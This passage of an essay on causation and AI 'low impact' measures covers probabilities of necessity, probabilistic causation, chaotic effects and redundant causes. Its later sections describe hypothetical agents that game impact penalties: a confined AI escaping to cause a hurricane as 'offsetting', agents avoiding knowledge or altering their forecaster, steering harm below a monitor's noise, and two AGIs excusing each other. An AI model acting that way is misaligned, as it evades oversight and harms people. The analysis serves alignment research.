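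More detailed records can help determine PN. Suppose the vase stands on the left half of its stand in half the runs and on the right half in the others, and a camera records its position. Vases on the left break 20% of the time without the short cut and never with it, while vases on the right never break without the short cut and break 60% of the time with it. The averages are still 10% without the short cut and 30% with it. But every vase that breaks after a short cut was on the right, where it would have been safe without the short cut, so PN is exactly 1 and the records confirm something like the sliding model.

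Tian and Pearl also combine experiments with records of what people choose. In a lawsuit they invented, a patient took a drug voluntarily and died. In the randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 without it. The trial alone puts the probability of necessity (PN) at 12.5% or more. Among people who chose freely, half took the drug, and the death rates were 2 per 1,000 for users and 28 per 1,000 for non-users. Overall, 15 per 1,000 died, compared with the 14 expected from the trial if nobody had taken the drug. Deaths among users account for 1 per 1,000 people, the same as this excess, so all of the users who died would have lived without the drug.

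The numbers are contrived, as Tian and Pearl say, but a designer could apply the same method to the robot by comparing runs in which it picked its own path with runs in which an operator assigned one. Knowledge of the causal structure, even if incomplete, also helps tighten the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses such knowledge to rule out some of the models that would otherwise fit the data.

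### The Gumbel-max model

When the data don't determine which model is right, we can still choose one by assumption. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) propose one that works for any Markov decision process with discrete states.

They begin with an example of two programs with the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. One action leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and another with probabilities 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A program can draw an outcome by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of these lengths and choosing the piece that contains a random number u. Suppose the first action produced outcome 2, so u was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the second action, the same u gives outcome 3 if the program orders the pieces 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if it orders them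 1, 2, 4, 3.

This makes the advice to reuse the seed harder to defend, because the counterfactual depends on a detail of the code that no programmer meant as a claim about the world. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) notes that people usually ignore the random number generator behind a probabilistic model, treating it as an implementation detail.

Oberst and Sontag also find the switch from outcome 2 to outcome 3 unreasonable in itself. The second action leaves the probability of 2 unchanged and makes 3 less likely, so why would the outcome move from 2 to 3? They rule out such switches with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and p′_i its probability under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

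p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i,

that is, only if the alternative favours j more than it favours i.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each possible outcome j, it draws u_j uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets g_j = −log(−log u_j), which gives g_j a Gumbel distribution. The actual outcome is the j with the largest value of log p_j + g_j, so each j occurs with probability exactly p_j. To find a counterfactual outcome, one draws values of g_j that are consistent with what happened, keeps them fixed, replaces each p_j with p′_j, and again picks the j with the largest value.

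The vase has only two outcomes, so the result depends only on D, the Gumbel number for "broken" minus the one for "whole". With the short cut, the vase breaks if D exceeds log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Without it, the vase breaks if D exceeds log(0.9/0.1), about 2.20. Any D above 2.20 is also above 0.85, so the short cut never saves a vase that would otherwise break. This is the threshold model again, and PN = (0.3 − 0.1)/0.3 = 2/3.

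Oberst and Sontag prove that this holds in general. With two actions and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that an action which raises the overall risk never prevents the harm in any single case. Under monotonicity, PN is at its lower bound whenever the action raises the risk, so an impact measure built on the Gumbel-max model would always use the value most favorable to the robot.

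Whether 2/3 is correct depends on how the shaking affects the vase. Suppose the shaking only adds a second way for the vase to break, so that V = max(K, S), where K is the person's accident and S is a fall caused by the shaking. Then the short cut can't save a vase, and 2/3 is correct. But this conclusion relies on knowing the physical effect of the shaking, because the Gumbel-max model would also give 2/3 if the shaking slid vases to safety.

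An example by Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), which Beckers reports, makes the monotonicity assumption look much worse. A person playing Russian roulette must choose between a six-chamber gun and a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet, and spin the cylinder before firing. The chances of death are 1/6 and 1/7. Suppose the person picks the six-chamber gun and dies. If the two spins are independent, as Gelman and Mikhaeil assume, the probability that the person would have survived with the other gun is 6/7. Under monotonicity it is 1 − (1/7)/(1/6), or only 1/7, as though the person's bad luck would probably have carried over to the other gun.

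Oberst and Sontag say that no data could test their model, though it may be realistic in some settings, and that they do not know whether other models for more than two outcomes meet the same conditions. They used it to find cases for people to check. In a simulation of 1,000 patients with sepsis, a treatment policy learned from incomplete records looked better than the existing one by standard methods but was worse. Oberst and Sontag used counterfactuals to pick out the roughly 10% of cases in which a patient had died but, according to the learned model, would have survived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

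A wrong counterfactual in that setting wastes some of a doctor's time, but in an impact penalty it would change what the robot does, and nobody would review the individual case.

### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

The three vase models differ, and it isn't obvious that one of them must be correct. Tian and Pearl treat the background variables as real circumstances that nobody has measured, such as how close the vase was to the edge, and the probabilities as expressing ignorance of those circumstances. On this view, one of the models is true of the room, even if no experiment will show which.

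Dawid and Senn reject this. They argue that it makes sense to speak of a definite outcome for the path not taken only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that follows. Even then, they see no point in imagining what one could know with information one doesn't have. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, agrees with Dawid up to a point. Data can refute a claim about the outcomes on either path, such as the 10% or the 30%, but never one about how the two outcomes go together in a single run.

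Tian and Pearl say their approach suits cases in which the hidden circumstances stay constant, such as a faulty part in a machine or a patient's genes. They accept that it suits an economy less well, because new shocks keep arriving, and that it fails for quantum events, where no hidden circumstance determines the result. This gives a rough test for the vase room. The comparison is clear if what happens to the vase depends on where it stood before the robot moved, because "the same luck" then means the same position. If it depends on a stumble that nothing had determined in advance, there is no such fact to hold constant.

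Philosophers have had the same argument about conditionals in ordinary language. David Lewis held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world where both A and C happen is more similar to the actual world than any where A happens and C does not. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, objects that no fact makes such a sentence true when the outcome is a matter of chance. If a coin is truly random and nobody tosses it, it is false that it would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails. He extends this to almost everything people say about what would have happened, since quantum mechanics gives even a dropped plate some tiny chance of not falling.

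Hájek argues that a very high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. His example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999999 and is tossed 100 million times. If a high chance were enough, each toss would land heads, and so all of them would. But the chance of all heads is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule they would not all land heads. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a longer series of tosses produces the same contradiction.

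A defender of Lewis can say instead that worlds with freak quantum events are very unlike ours, so they don't count. Hájek thinks this amounts to denying that the freak event might have happened, although according to physics it might have. Williams (2007) concedes that the case against Lewis's original account of chancy worlds is strong, and offers a revised measure of similarity. Mellor (2018), in *Chances and Conditionals*, denies that chances make counterfactuals false, because a chance is compatible with hidden variables that settle the outcome. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, goes further and proposes that there are facts about what would have happened that nothing else explains. Hájek rejects this view in *Contra counterfactism*.

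Such facts would make the counterfactuals true, but a robot could not use them because it could never observe them. On Hájek's view, "the vase would have stayed whole" is false whenever the vase had any chance of breaking anyway. Under the but-for test, a cart that ran into the stand in an empty room would then not count as the cause of the break.

However, Hájek's argument does not undermine counterfactuals about chances. He accepts that if someone had tossed the fair coin, it would have had an even chance of heads. Similarly, without the short cut the vase would have had a 90% chance of staying whole. A penalty could use that probability instead of a yes-or-no answer about whether the vase would have stayed whole.

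### Which luck to keep

Replacing every outcome with its probability would bring back the 18% of spurious differences. If a vase broke while the robot was idle, the break would be compared with a baseline in which the vase had a 90% chance of surviving. The baseline therefore has to keep some of the actual luck, at least the luck that the robot did not influence.

Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* describes an old puzzle in which a man, Lucky, bets on tails just before someone else tosses a truly random coin, and it lands heads. Most people agree that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won, because his bet had no influence on the toss. The usual explanation is that when we imagine the alternative, we should hold fixed whatever the change does not causally affect. By this rule, a robot on the far side of the room should treat the person's accident as fixed.

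Loewenstein thinks the popular answer is wrong. If the coin is truly random, replaying events from the moment of the bet could give either result, whether or not the bet influenced the toss. She suggests that people trust the opposite intuition because the outcomes they care about in daily life are nearly determined. She also sees no good reason to keep only causally independent events fixed, since the coin's chances would have been the same if Lucky had tossed it himself.

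Her argument is persuasive as an account of what the sentence means. But an impact measure is meant to find the robot's contribution, and redrawing events that the robot never touched can only obscure it. Loewenstein points out that a rule that keeps those events fixed can't be used to define causation without circularity, because anyone who uses it needs to know what causes what before working out the counterfactual. This limitation is acceptable for a designer who already has a causal model of the room.

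Beckers makes the rule precise for models in which some randomness is irreducible. A variable keeps its actual value if none of its direct causes change, and otherwise gets a fresh draw at its new probability. If the model contains only the robot's path and the vase, changing the path gives the vase a fresh draw with a 10% risk of breaking, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.9. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), Galhotra and Halpern derive the same values from an independence assumption, and Beckers shows that the two approaches are equivalent for PN.

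Fresh draws give the natural answer for the two guns but an odd one when an action barely changes the risk. Suppose the robot's path raises the vase's risk of breaking from 10% to 10.1%. If the vase breaks, PN is 0.9 with fresh draws but about 0.01 under the threshold model. If the path had no effect on the vase at all, there would be no fresh draw and PN would be 0.

The odd result arises because the model leaves out the person, and Beckers restricts the account to models that include every relevant cause. We can fix this by including the person's accident K and the fall from shaking S as separate variables. Without the short cut, K keeps its actual value, since the robot's path doesn't influence it, and S becomes 0. To match the original 30% risk, S must have probability 2/9 on the short cut, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. The vase breaks in 30% of short-cut runs. In 0.9 × 2/9 = 20% of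 runs, it breaks from the shaking alone and would have survived without the short cut. PN is therefore 2/3, and a tiny nudge now gets a tiny share of the blame.

Two engineers could therefore apply the same rule to the same data and get 0.9 and 2/3, depending on whether their model has a separate variable for the person. The second engineer's model is better if it describes the room correctly, but checking that requires looking at how vases break, because both models fit the overall breakage rates.

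### Deciding on averages

Dawid and Senn would have the robot avoid the problem, though they are writing about medicine. They argue against a proposal by Mueller and Pearl that doctors should consider how likely a treatment is to help a patient who would not have recovered without it, and how likely it is to harm one who would have. In their example, 49% of treated patients recover and 21% of untreated ones. This means that between 28% and 49% of patients would recover only if treated, and between 0% and 21% would recover only if untreated. Dawid and Senn say that these ranges should not affect the decision, because treating everyone gives the most recoveries and any rule that departs from the averages will lead to fewer.

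Comparing averages seems right for a robot that only has to keep vases whole. It should compare 30% with 10%, and it doesn't need to distinguish the threshold model from the sliding model. The objection is that the robot that trades vases has an average effect of zero.

Averages can also detect that robot's effect if they take account of what it could see. Dawid and Senn's averages are always conditional on what the decision-maker knows about the case. To save exactly the vases that the person is about to break, the robot must recognise those runs in advance, perhaps from the way the person is walking. It lowers the risk of a broken vase from 100% to 0% in those runs and raises it from 0% to 11% in the others. Weighted by how often each kind of run occurs, the sizes of these changes add up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%. This is the same figure as in the same-context comparison, but calculating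 it doesn't require the seed.

A robot that trades vases it cannot tell apart would still pass, but it could not be doing so on purpose. For training a robot, conditional averages may therefore achieve most of what Krakovna and colleagues wanted from the seed, as long as the designer can record the robot's observations and estimate the risks from them.

They don't help the owner who wants to know why a particular vase broke. Dawid has spent decades discouraging statisticians from using counterfactuals, but in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) he admits that he hasn't been able to escape them, "which annoys me".

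## Raising the probability of an effect, and chaotic effects

If chance affected whether a vase broke, there may be no definite answer to what would have happened to it without the robot. Some philosophers therefore define causation in terms of probability, so that an agent causes an effect if it makes the effect more likely than it would otherwise have been.

### From Suppes to Markov decision processes

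The philosopher Patrick Suppes published a well-known version in 1970, and Hans Reichenbach's equivalent one had appeared in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), both count an event C as a cause of a later event E if

- P(E | C) > P(E | not C), and
- no event B that happens before C, or at the same time, "screens off" C from E, meaning that P(E | C and B) = P(E | B).

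The second condition rules out mere correlations. Suppose again that the person comes in on half of all runs and breaks the vase in 20% of those, and that the robot beeps whenever it sees them. The vase breaks in 20% of runs with a beep and in none without one, so the beep meets the first condition. But once we know that the person came in, learning that the robot beeped doesn't change the probability that the vase breaks, so the beep fails the second condition.

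An action can also raise the risk on every kind of run and still fail the first condition. Suppose a short cut adds 5 percentage points to the vase's risk whether or not the person is there, but the robot takes it on 90% of the runs when the room is empty and on 10% of the runs when the person is there. The vase then breaks in 7% of runs with the short cut and 18% of runs without it, so the short cut looks protective. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In 1979 Nancy Cartwright proposed comparing the probabilities with the other causes of the effect held fixed (here, the person's presence). This is circular as a definition of causation, like the rule that holds causally unaffected events fixed, but a designer with a causal model can still use it.

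Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, compared chances in different possible worlds instead of conditional probabilities. If C and E both happened, E depends causally on C if, without C, the chance of E immediately after the time of C would have been much less than it actually was. "Much less" means less by a large factor, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 10%. In Lewis's example, someone connects a bomb to a randomizer with a low setting, which makes an explosion unlikely. If the bomb does go off, that person still caused the explosion, because its chance would have been far lower with no bomb.

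This version deals with the beep directly, because if the robot had stayed silent, the person would still have come in and the chance of a breakage would have been the same. It also works when C was certain to happen, as when a robot's policy always picks the same action. In that case "not C" has probability zero, so P(E | not C) is undefined.

The short cut raised the vase's risk of breaking from 10% to 30%. If the vase broke, these frequencies put the probability that it would have survived without the short cut between 2/3 and 1, so a critic might say that the short cut was only probably the cause. Lewis replies that this assumes the vase would definitely have broken anyway in some runs and definitely would not have in the others. If the outcome is truly a matter of chance, runs don't divide this way, and on Lewis's version an action that raises the chance enough is a cause outright. But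 Lewis doesn't say how much is enough, so it is unclear whether tripling the chance qualifies.

Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted the idea to the formal setting that impact measures use. Let E be a set of final states, such as those with a broken vase, and let C be a set of other states. C is a "global" cause of E if every policy π that has some chance of reaching C satisfies

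Pr_π(reach E | reach C) > Pr_π(reach E).

C is a "strict" cause if the inequality also holds separately for each state in C, given that the run reaches that state before any other in C. In one of their examples, the overall chance of reaching E is 1/2, but it is 1 from state c₁ and 1/4 from state c₂. Runs that reach either state have a 5/8 chance of reaching E, so the two states together are a global cause. They are not a strict cause, because the chance from c₂ is below 1/2.

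Baier and colleagues require the inequality under every policy because they want causes to be a feature of the environment rather than of one way of behaving. An example from an earlier version of their work, *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022), shows an odd consequence. In the vase room, suppose the robot can either drive into the vase or take a path that leads over a loose floorboard half the time. If the robot crosses the board, the vase has a 1/2 chance of falling; otherwise the path is safe. A robot that always takes the path breaks the vase in 1/4 of runs, so reaching the board raises the risk to 1/2. But a robot that tosses a coin between the two options breaks it in 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8 of runs. Under that policy, reaching the board lowers the risk to 1/2, so the board is not a cause.

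A robot's lesser dangers can therefore fail to count as causes merely because the robot could have done something worse. This makes the definition a poor basis for blame. Baier and colleagues mention an alternative by Dimitrova and colleagues, which compares policies that take a particular action with policies that do not. This comparison is much closer to what an impact measure does.

The two kinds of cause also differ in how hard they are to check. For a given set C, a computer can check the strict condition in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Checking the global condition is in the class coNP, which means that whenever the condition fails, there is a short proof of the failure that a computer can check quickly, though finding that proof may be hard. Testing only policies that depend on the current state is not enough, because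 the only policy that violates the condition may be one that acts differently on its first and second visits to a state.

A designer may also want to find the set C that comes before the largest share of breakages. This takes polynomial time for strict causes, but for global causes even deciding whether some set reaches a given share is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. Baier and colleagues still recommend global causes for asking which of several agents' decisions might bring about an effect, because each agent controls only some of the states.

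### A cause that lowers the risk, and a near miss that raises it

Suppose the person stumbles towards the stand and has a 50% chance of breaking the vase. The robot swings its cart between the person and the stand. This is certain to stop the person, but the cart has a 10% chance of knocking the vase over, and on this run it does. The robot broke the vase, even though its action reduced the risk from 50% to 10%.

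Now suppose two robots reverse past the stand at the same moment, each with an independent 50% chance of hitting it. The first hits the stand and the second just misses. The second robot's move raised the chance of a breakage from 50% to 75%, but it broke nothing. Hitchcock (2004), in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, uses the same numbers in an example of two gunmen shooting at a Ming vase.

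Lewis could say that an increase from 50% to 75% is too small to count, but the same problem arises with larger increases. Suppose the first robot had only a 5% chance of hitting the stand and hit it by bad luck. The second robot then raised the chance from 5% to 52.5%, more than tenfold, so its near miss would count as a cause.

Lewis handles the first case well by looking for intermediate events. He defines causation as a chain of one or more steps of causal dependence. Each step has to raise the chance of the next event, but the first event need not raise the chance of the last. Here the intermediate event is the cart touching the stand after stopping the person. If the robot had not moved, the cart would almost certainly not have touched the stand. If the robot had still moved but the cart had narrowly missed the stand, the vase would almost certainly have survived, because the person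 was no longer a danger to it. The robot therefore caused the break in two steps.

This answer depends on an intermediate event that happens after the other danger has passed. If the person is still falling towards the vase when the cart hits it, there may be no such event. Chains also can't help with the near miss, because they can only add causes to the list, not remove them.

Hitchcock prefers to make every causal claim relative to a particular alternative. In his example, which comes from Deborah Rosen, a golfer slices a ball into a tree and it bounces off the trunk for a hole-in-one. The slice caused the hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but not compared with a clean shot. Likewise, the robot's move caused the break compared with stopping the person and keeping the cart clear of the stand, which carried no risk, but not compared with standing still, which carried a 50% risk.

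Both statements seem true, and Hitchcock thinks no alternative is objectively the right one. A designer who used this account would therefore have to choose an alternative, which is again the problem of choosing a baseline.

### Repairs for the near miss

A natural response is to describe the effect more precisely. Hitchcock gives the example of Barney, who smokes, spends a lot of time in the sun and gets skin cancer. Smoking raised the probability that Barney would get cancer, but not the probability that he would get skin cancer, so it did not cause his illness. Similarly, the second robot may have raised the probability that the vase would break, but not the probability that a blow on the left side would break it.

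Hitchcock finds this less convincing for the vase. It works only if there is some description of the breakage whose probability the second robot did not raise at all, and the robot might have made even that exact breakage slightly more likely, for instance by shaking the floor. People don't check for this before concluding that a near miss didn't break anything.

Another response is to require a physical process that connects the cause to the effect. The first cart touched the stand and the second did not. But light and sound from the second cart also reached the vase, so the theory needs a rule for which processes count, and Hitchcock doubts that it can have one without relying on probabilities again. Some causes have no connecting process at all. For example, a robot that holds the person back causes the vase to survive without touching it. An impact measure that required contact would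 therefore miss this interference, which it is supposed to discourage.

The philosopher Ned Hall suggested comparing the chances shortly before the effect instead of immediately after the action. Once the second cart has rolled past the stand, the vase is in no more danger than if that robot had never moved. This works if the second cart's chance of hitting the stand falls to zero before the vase breaks. If a small chance remains until the last moment, the near miss still counts as a cause, although our judgement of the case does not seem to depend on such details.

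Luke Fenton-Glynn's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents in simplified form, requires that the action, taken together with what actually followed it, raise the probability of the effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy hits it and Billy misses, although his throw had raised the chance of a breakage from 50% to 95%. Given that Suzy's rock hit, the chance of a breakage is 95% if Billy threw and missed, and 95.05% if he never threw, because the model allows a tiny chance of a hit without a throw. So Billy's throw is not a cause. But this result requires separate variables for whether each rock hit the bottle. If the model has variables only for the throws and the breakage, Billy's throw counts as a cause.

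In other cases the original account gives the right answer without changes. Hitchcock describes two people pulling on the same rope, which has a 50% chance of breaking if either pulls alone and a 75% chance if both do. If it breaks, it would be wrong to say that only one of them broke it, because both added to the strain and whether the rope broke under that strain was a matter of chance. Two robots that shake the floor together are like the people pulling the rope, while two carts that pass the stand separately are like the gunmen. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to tell which kind of case it is.

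### What the account measures

The near miss suggests that the account measures the risk an agent imposed rather than the effects the agent caused. The second robot raised the risk to the vase by 25 percentage points whether or not it went on to hit the stand.

Imposed risk is enough for planning. Suppose the second robot loses β times the risk it adds, or 0.25β on every run. Under the but-for test it would lose β whenever it hit the stand and the first robot missed, which also happens in a quarter of runs. The expected penalty is the same, so the robot has the same reason to keep away, but the penalty for risk does not vary with luck. Imposed risk also suits an insurer who has to set a price before the outcome is known.

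The two penalties can differ when an action prevents some breakages and causes others. A robot that cuts the vase's risk from 50% to 10% scores well by this measure, even on the run where its cart breaks the vase. That is reasonable for judging its policy, but it doesn't help the owner, who wants to know which robot to repair. A rule that blames a robot that nearly broke the vase along with the one that did can't tell the owner which to repair.

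### When every act changes everything

A moving cart also stirs the air. Weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until they change which storms occur, so the robot's choice of path eventually affects the weather everywhere. Running the baseline with the same random draws does not remove this difference. If a storm hits another town because the cart moved, the storm's new path is an effect of the robot under the but-for test.

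If an impact measure counts all such differences, every act will eventually get the maximum impact score. Suppose that maximum is 1, and the straight line is again worth 10 and the detour 9. With a penalty weight of β = 3, the straight line has a net value of 7, the detour 6 and standing still 0, so the robot drives into the vase. With β = 12, both routes have a net value below zero, so the robot never moves. No weight makes it take the detour, because the penalty is the same for both routes.

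*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls the result "chaotic permissiveness". An agent that is already changing the weather as much as possible gets no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose. *Low impact* also points out that the fault might not appear in training. An agent with a simple model of the world may think that most of its actions affect very little, so the penalty seems to work. It would stop working once the agent learned that everything it does affects everything else.

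### Comparing two forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to solve this by comparing probabilities instead of actual outcomes. Their agent maximizes U = u − μR, where u is a bounded reward for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the penalty's weight. Let X mean that the AI was switched on. They suggest sending the signal that starts the AI through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. "Not X" then has a probability above zero, so the agent can compare its forecast of the world given X with its forecast given not X.

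Armstrong and Levinstein use a very close election as an example of an effect that should not count. An AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but many other trivial events could have done the same, and nobody could have predicted the result from the breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask which changes the agent could have predicted.

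The two forecasts need a common vocabulary. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so its probability is zero in one forecast or the other. Armstrong and Levinstein use "coarse-graining", which groups together all worlds that agree on a long list of variables. The list might have billions of entries, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is the largest difference in probability for any one list:

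R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|.

Nobody has to measure all these variables, because the agent only estimates the probabilities. The list is long so that a powerful agent could hardly take over the world without affecting at least one of the variables.

In the vase room, suppose the only variable is whether the vase breaks. A robot that raises the risk from 10% to 30% gets R = 0.2. The robot that prevents every accident but breaks as many vases itself gets R = 0, because the overall risk is still 10%. If we add a second variable for whether the person was heading for the stand, there are four possible combinations, and this robot changes the probability of each by 0.1. R is then 0.1, so a more detailed description can reveal that the robot has replaced accidental breakages with its own, even when the overall risk is unchanged.

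A very detailed description causes a different problem if we take the formula literally. With billions of uncertain variables, every complete list of values is extremely improbable in both forecasts, so even the largest difference in probability is tiny. R would hardly change even if the robot were certain to break the vase. R would still be large for an agent that forces the world into one predictable state, because one list then becomes very probable. For ordinary damage, it would be better to add up the absolute differences over all the lists and halve the total. In the example with four combinations, this gives 0.2, the same figure as a comparison under the same random draws. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work.

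Comparing probabilities also avoids the spurious differences that independent draws produce. Suppose a storm will hit one of a hundred towns, each with a 1% chance, and the robot's movements change the storm's path unpredictably. Each town's chance is still 1%, so the two forecasts are the same, although independent draws from them would differ 99% of the time. Naiff and Goel suggest a version for Markov decision processes that averages the largest difference between the variables in the two worlds. If the baseline is random and independent of the actual run, this version penalizes the robot for the storm's unpredictability even when the robot hasn't changed any odds.

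### The butterfly objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to coarse-grained measures with a story. Someone asks a confined AI whether a computer program will halt. The AI answers "yes", the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes that its answer prevented the hurricane, so it escapes and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane, to keep the world close to its baseline.

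The story describes offsetting on a huge scale. It shows that a large penalty for changing the world can give an agent a reason to seize control of it. Arbital gives a similar example, in which an agent builds a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

Defenders of the proposal reply that the penalty depends on what the agent can predict, and a sneeze hardly changes its forecast. A simple model shows why. Suppose a hurricane forms only if an odd number of small independent events take place. One extra sneeze then always changes the outcome. But if the agent has a probability p_i of being wrong about event i, the sneeze changes its probability of a hurricane by only

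(1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) ⋯ (1 − 2p_n).

With a thousand events and an agent that is 99% sure about each, this is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The sneeze would matter to the forecast only if the agent knew almost everything else about the weather. By the same reasoning, a deliberate hurricane now counts as an effect of the agent's action, because an agent that can steer a storm towards a town must expect it to arrive there, and so its forecast changes a great deal.

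This reply seems good for chaotic effects, but some large effects are not chaotic. The answer "yes" might complete a mathematical proof that the AI expects to lead to a new energy technology. Or the AI might foresee that its answer will lead a researcher to leave their partner, and go to extreme lengths to reunite the couple. In these cases the forecast changes, and the AI again has a reason to offset the effect. Comparing forecasts therefore solves the problem of chaotic effects but not the problem of offsetting, which comes from using a world without the AI as the baseline.

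### Victims nobody can identify

Arbital raises a different worry about counting only foreseeable effects. If an agent releases a poison without knowing whom it will harm, the harm might not count, because the agent can't predict the victims any better than it can predict which town a storm will hit.

The two cases differ in the expected number of people harmed. Stirring the air changes which people a storm harms, but not how many the agent expects it to harm. If the poison will kill one person out of a thousand, each person's risk rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the expected number of deaths rises by one. A measure that includes this expected number can therefore penalize the poison without penalizing every movement of air.

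Comparing whole forecasts is not always enough, even if they include the total number of deaths. In a city with about 8,000 independent deaths a year, the total varies by chance by roughly 90 either way. One extra death shifts the probabilities of the possible totals by less than half a percentage point, so the penalty would be very small. In another of their proposals, Armstrong and Levinstein treat an effect as small if later evidence could hardly reveal it, as with the life of a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. By that standard, a random killing in a large enough city has almost no impact, even though it raises the expected number of deaths by one.

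The designer therefore has to decide which totals matter, and can't do so by predictability alone. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years by amounts the AI can estimate. If the measure counted displaced mass, killing all humans would count as a trivial effect by comparison. A list of variables that gives the right answer must already reflect what people care about, which weakens the hope that low impact would be easier to specify than human values.

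The penalty also depends on what the agent knows. An agent that has never learned that a substance is poisonous forecasts no deaths and receives no penalty, so it may have a reason not to find out. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about a related problem, in which an agent modifies the part of itself that estimates the probabilities. A designer could use a separate forecasting system that the agent can't alter. But if the agent understood the weather better than that system, it could steer a hurricane with small movements that the system treats as noise, and it would again receive no penalty for the hurricane.

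## Effects that would have happened anyway

A comparison with inaction, whether it uses one baseline run or a whole forecast, attributes to the robot only what would have been different without it. If the robot's cart breaks the vase but a second robot would have broken it anyway, this but-for test does not attribute the breakage to the first robot.

Philosophers call this redundant causation. *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, one of two potential causes clearly did the damage and the other was only a backup. In the second, nothing singles out either one as the cause. An example with two robots and one vase shows the main varieties.

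### Four cases with two robots

In early preemption, the second robot waits at the door with orders to take the straight line if the first robot doesn't. It sees the first robot set off, so it stays where it is. The first robot's cart then breaks the vase. Most people would say that only the first robot broke it.

In late preemption, both robots take the straight line, with the first a second ahead. The first robot's cart knocks the vase off its stand, and the second robot's cart hits the empty stand. The usual verdict is the same, but here the second robot was still on its way when the vase broke, and only the breakage stopped it from doing the damage. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have attacked and killed everyone there. Their intuition is that the drone harmed the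 refugees, even though the refugees would have died anyway.

Trumping, which Jonathan Schaffer described in *Trumping Preemption* (2000), is a stranger case. Schaffer imagined a law of nature under which the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight, so a second, identical spell has no effect. Lewis uses a major and a sergeant who both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the higher rank if orders conflict, so they advance because of the major. In the vase example, the shelf could be motorised and accept commands from both robots, but follow the first robot's if they conflict. Both robots send the command to tilt, and the vase slides off. Both signals reach the shelf, so nothing interrupts the second robot's, yet the usual verdict is that the first robot's command broke the vase.

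That verdict is less secure than the other two. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, finds little reason to treat trumping as preemption. Lewis admits that hearing the major might block the sergeant's order somewhere in a soldier's brain, which would make this a case of ordinary preemption. In the shelf case, an engineer could read the program to find out whether it discards the second robot's command.

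In symmetric overdetermination, both carts hit the stand at the same moment, each hard enough to break the vase. Lewis thinks people are unsure whether each collision is a cause or only the two together are, though nobody would call one a cause and not the other. Because of this uncertainty, he doesn't use such cases to test theories. The designer of an impact measure can't set them aside so easily, because the penalty has to be some number.

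The but-for test names neither robot in any of the four cases.

### Robots that excuse each other

This failure affects what the robots do. Suppose each robot can take the straight line for a reward of 10 or the detour for 9, and loses 3 if the vase's state differs from the baseline. Each robot's baseline is a run where it stays idle and the other robot acts as before.

If the second robot takes the detour, the first gets 10 − 3 = 7 on the straight line and 9 on the detour, so it also takes the detour. But if the second robot takes the straight line, the vase breaks whatever the first one does, so the first gets 10 on the straight line and 9 on the detour. When both take the straight line, neither gains by switching to the detour, and each scores more than it would if both took the detour.

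Comparing the room with its starting state would penalize both robots, but it would also penalize a robot for things that only the other one broke.

Arbital describes a larger version, the problem of the backup AGI, and credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing it. Two artificial general intelligences share a task, and if either fails to act, the other takes over all of it. Each predicts that the outcome would be almost the same if it did nothing, so each calculates that it has almost no impact, although together they may have a very large one. Suppose two robots clear a hall that contains ten vases, and each breaks five. If either stood still, the other would clear the whole hall and break all ten. Both robots therefore score zero, even though all ten vases would have survived if neither had run.

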